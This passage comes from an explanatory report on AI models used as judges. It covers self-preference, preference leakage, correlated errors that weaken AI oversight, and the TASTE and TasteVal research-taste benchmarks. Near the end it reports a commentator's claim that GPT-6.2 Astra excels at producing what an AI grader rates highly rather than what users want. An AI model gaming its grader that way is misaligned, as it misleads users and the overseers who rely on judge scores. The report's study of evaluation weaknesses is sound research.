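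Judges showed less of the harmful kind of self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before judging. This doesn't guarantee better training, since the reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' fiction experiment mostly trained worse policies than answer-only judges did.

In most self-judged training, the judge model wrote both responses in a pair, so a general preference for its own text doesn't favour either one. But the features behind that preference can still affect which response it picks. A judge that favours its own essays because they contain lists will also favour whichever of its own samples has the most lists.

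### Judges related to the model they assess

A judge's relation to the model it assesses can also distort how researchers measure progress. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined how judges assess "student" models trained on text generated by the judge or a related model. Each judge was biased towards its own student. A difference in quality can't explain this, because it should have led both judges to prefer the same student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and it was hard to detect on subjective questions.

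Several results on self-judging may have a similar problem. DICE trained partly on pairs that GPT-4 had rated, and its gains were measured on AlpacaEval, which also uses a GPT-4 judge. In the fiction experiment, the reference model that rated the stories had also labelled the judges' training data. Both cases involve ratings rather than generated text, so the size of the bias may differ. If leakage is generally stronger for small students, a related judge will exaggerate the gains of small models relative to large ones, and such tests could understate the advantage of scale.

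An unrelated judge avoids this problem only if it makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this using 130 models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. The researchers sorted the models into five bands by performance and compared each model with others in its band from different developers, to rule out similarity caused by a company copying its own earlier models. Models in the more capable bands made more similar mistakes.

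A comparison like this has to correct for accuracy, because more capable models give more correct answers and so agree more often even if their errors are unrelated. On questions with ten options, two models with unrelated errors would give the same answer 38% of the time if each were 60% accurate and 81% of the time if each were 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy.

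Faulty questions could still explain part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both know the right answer appear to make the same mistake. If 5% of questions had wrong keys, they would account for about an eighth of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but half the errors of one that scores 90%. The models also all predate the paper's publication in February 2025, so the finding doesn't show how similar the leading models of late 2026 are. Mistakes on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to judging essays or stories either. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that a judge from another company is independent.

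### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, many of which it had derived from proposals by human researchers.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.
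3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent tests.

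A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60% (the standard error is about 5 points). If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result alone is weak evidence of skill. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated each proposal separately, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The pairs also share proposals, so they provide less information than 92 independent pairs would. The test supports the conclusion that these models as a group scored well below the researchers, but it can't rank the models reliably.

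Fable 5 may have had consistent preferences that conflicted with the researchers' on part of the test, in which case taking more votes would make its labels worse. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models also shifted their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals was reversed. Averaging over both orders reduces this order effect, but it doesn't correct the excess weight given to how well a proposal answers its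 question.

The selection of proposals probably made the task harder too. Opus 4.6 both wrote and graded the candidate proposals, and only those that did well went forward, so much of the remaining difference in quality may have been undetectable to the model. Late rounds of self-rewarding are similar, because training has already removed many of the flaws that the judge can detect. Baig and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it accounts less well for the near-chance scores of models from other companies.

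The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, so the human figure of 77% applies to pairs with an unusually clear difference. The figure is 83% for pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there are only 50 such pairs. One commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computation and no web search. Another comment suggested letting several models debate, since the researchers had been able to discuss their scores. The labels record which proposal experienced researchers preferred, not which research would have succeeded.

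### What outside information can correct

A second judge helps if it makes different errors from the first. *Great Models Think Alike* found that less similar models were less biased judges and that training on their labels could bring larger gains. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which two judges agree, after enough votes to remove random errors, any wrong labels that remain are errors both judges share.

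| Two judges | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong on 25% of pairs, independently | 62.5% | 10% |
| Each wrong on 25%, half of the mistakes shared | 75% | 17% |
| Each wrong on 15%, four-fifths of the mistakes shared | 94% | 13% |

The more accurate judges in the last row leave a larger share of wrong labels than the independent judges in the first row, though they keep far more pairs. If models become more alike as they improve, agreement between them will be a less useful check than you would expect from their individual accuracy.

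Baig and colleagues gave some models the researchers' scoring rubric, examples of the researchers' preferences, or both, with mixed effects on TASTE.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

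The rubric helped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 most, by about 15 points each. Adding examples to it raised Kimi K3's score by 7 points but lowered Opus 5's by 10. With so few pairs, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The models' written justifications suggest that they often used the examples as shortcuts, for instance by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. The models were only prompted, so a judge might still learn more from the same labels through fine-tuning.

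A small set of human labels may be more useful for checking a judge than for teaching it. In the voting example, 100 correctly labelled pairs would be enough to distinguish the judge stuck at 75% from the one that reaches 95%, which is impossible from the judges' own votes. But reliable labels for difficult judgements take a lot of expert time. Each TASTE researcher spent about 30 minutes per question on scoring and discussion, for a total of 90 hours, or roughly an hour for every pair in the final test. Some disagreement would remain however long they spent, because in about a fifth of cases the researchers differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

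Checkable tasks give the judge feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so Moonshot used them to keep correcting Kimi K2's critic. Models can do very well at research decisions when they see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate, fixed model wrote the code and reported the outcomes. The score compares how much computation the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

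The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads on TasteVal, but cautions that leakage may have raised its score. Mowshowitz also finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. One would expect this behaviour from training against judges with exploitable errors.

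These scores are far better than the near-chance results on TASTE, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. TasteVal measures results while TASTE measures agreement with people, and Baig and colleagues tested neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.2 Astra. So it's unclear whether practice on checkable tasks would also correct a judge's opinions on other questions. Developers could instead run the proposed experiments and use the results as labels, but each TasteVal attempt can take up to 40 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip. Developers also can't yet run experiments on some questions in safety research, such as what risks future systems will pose.
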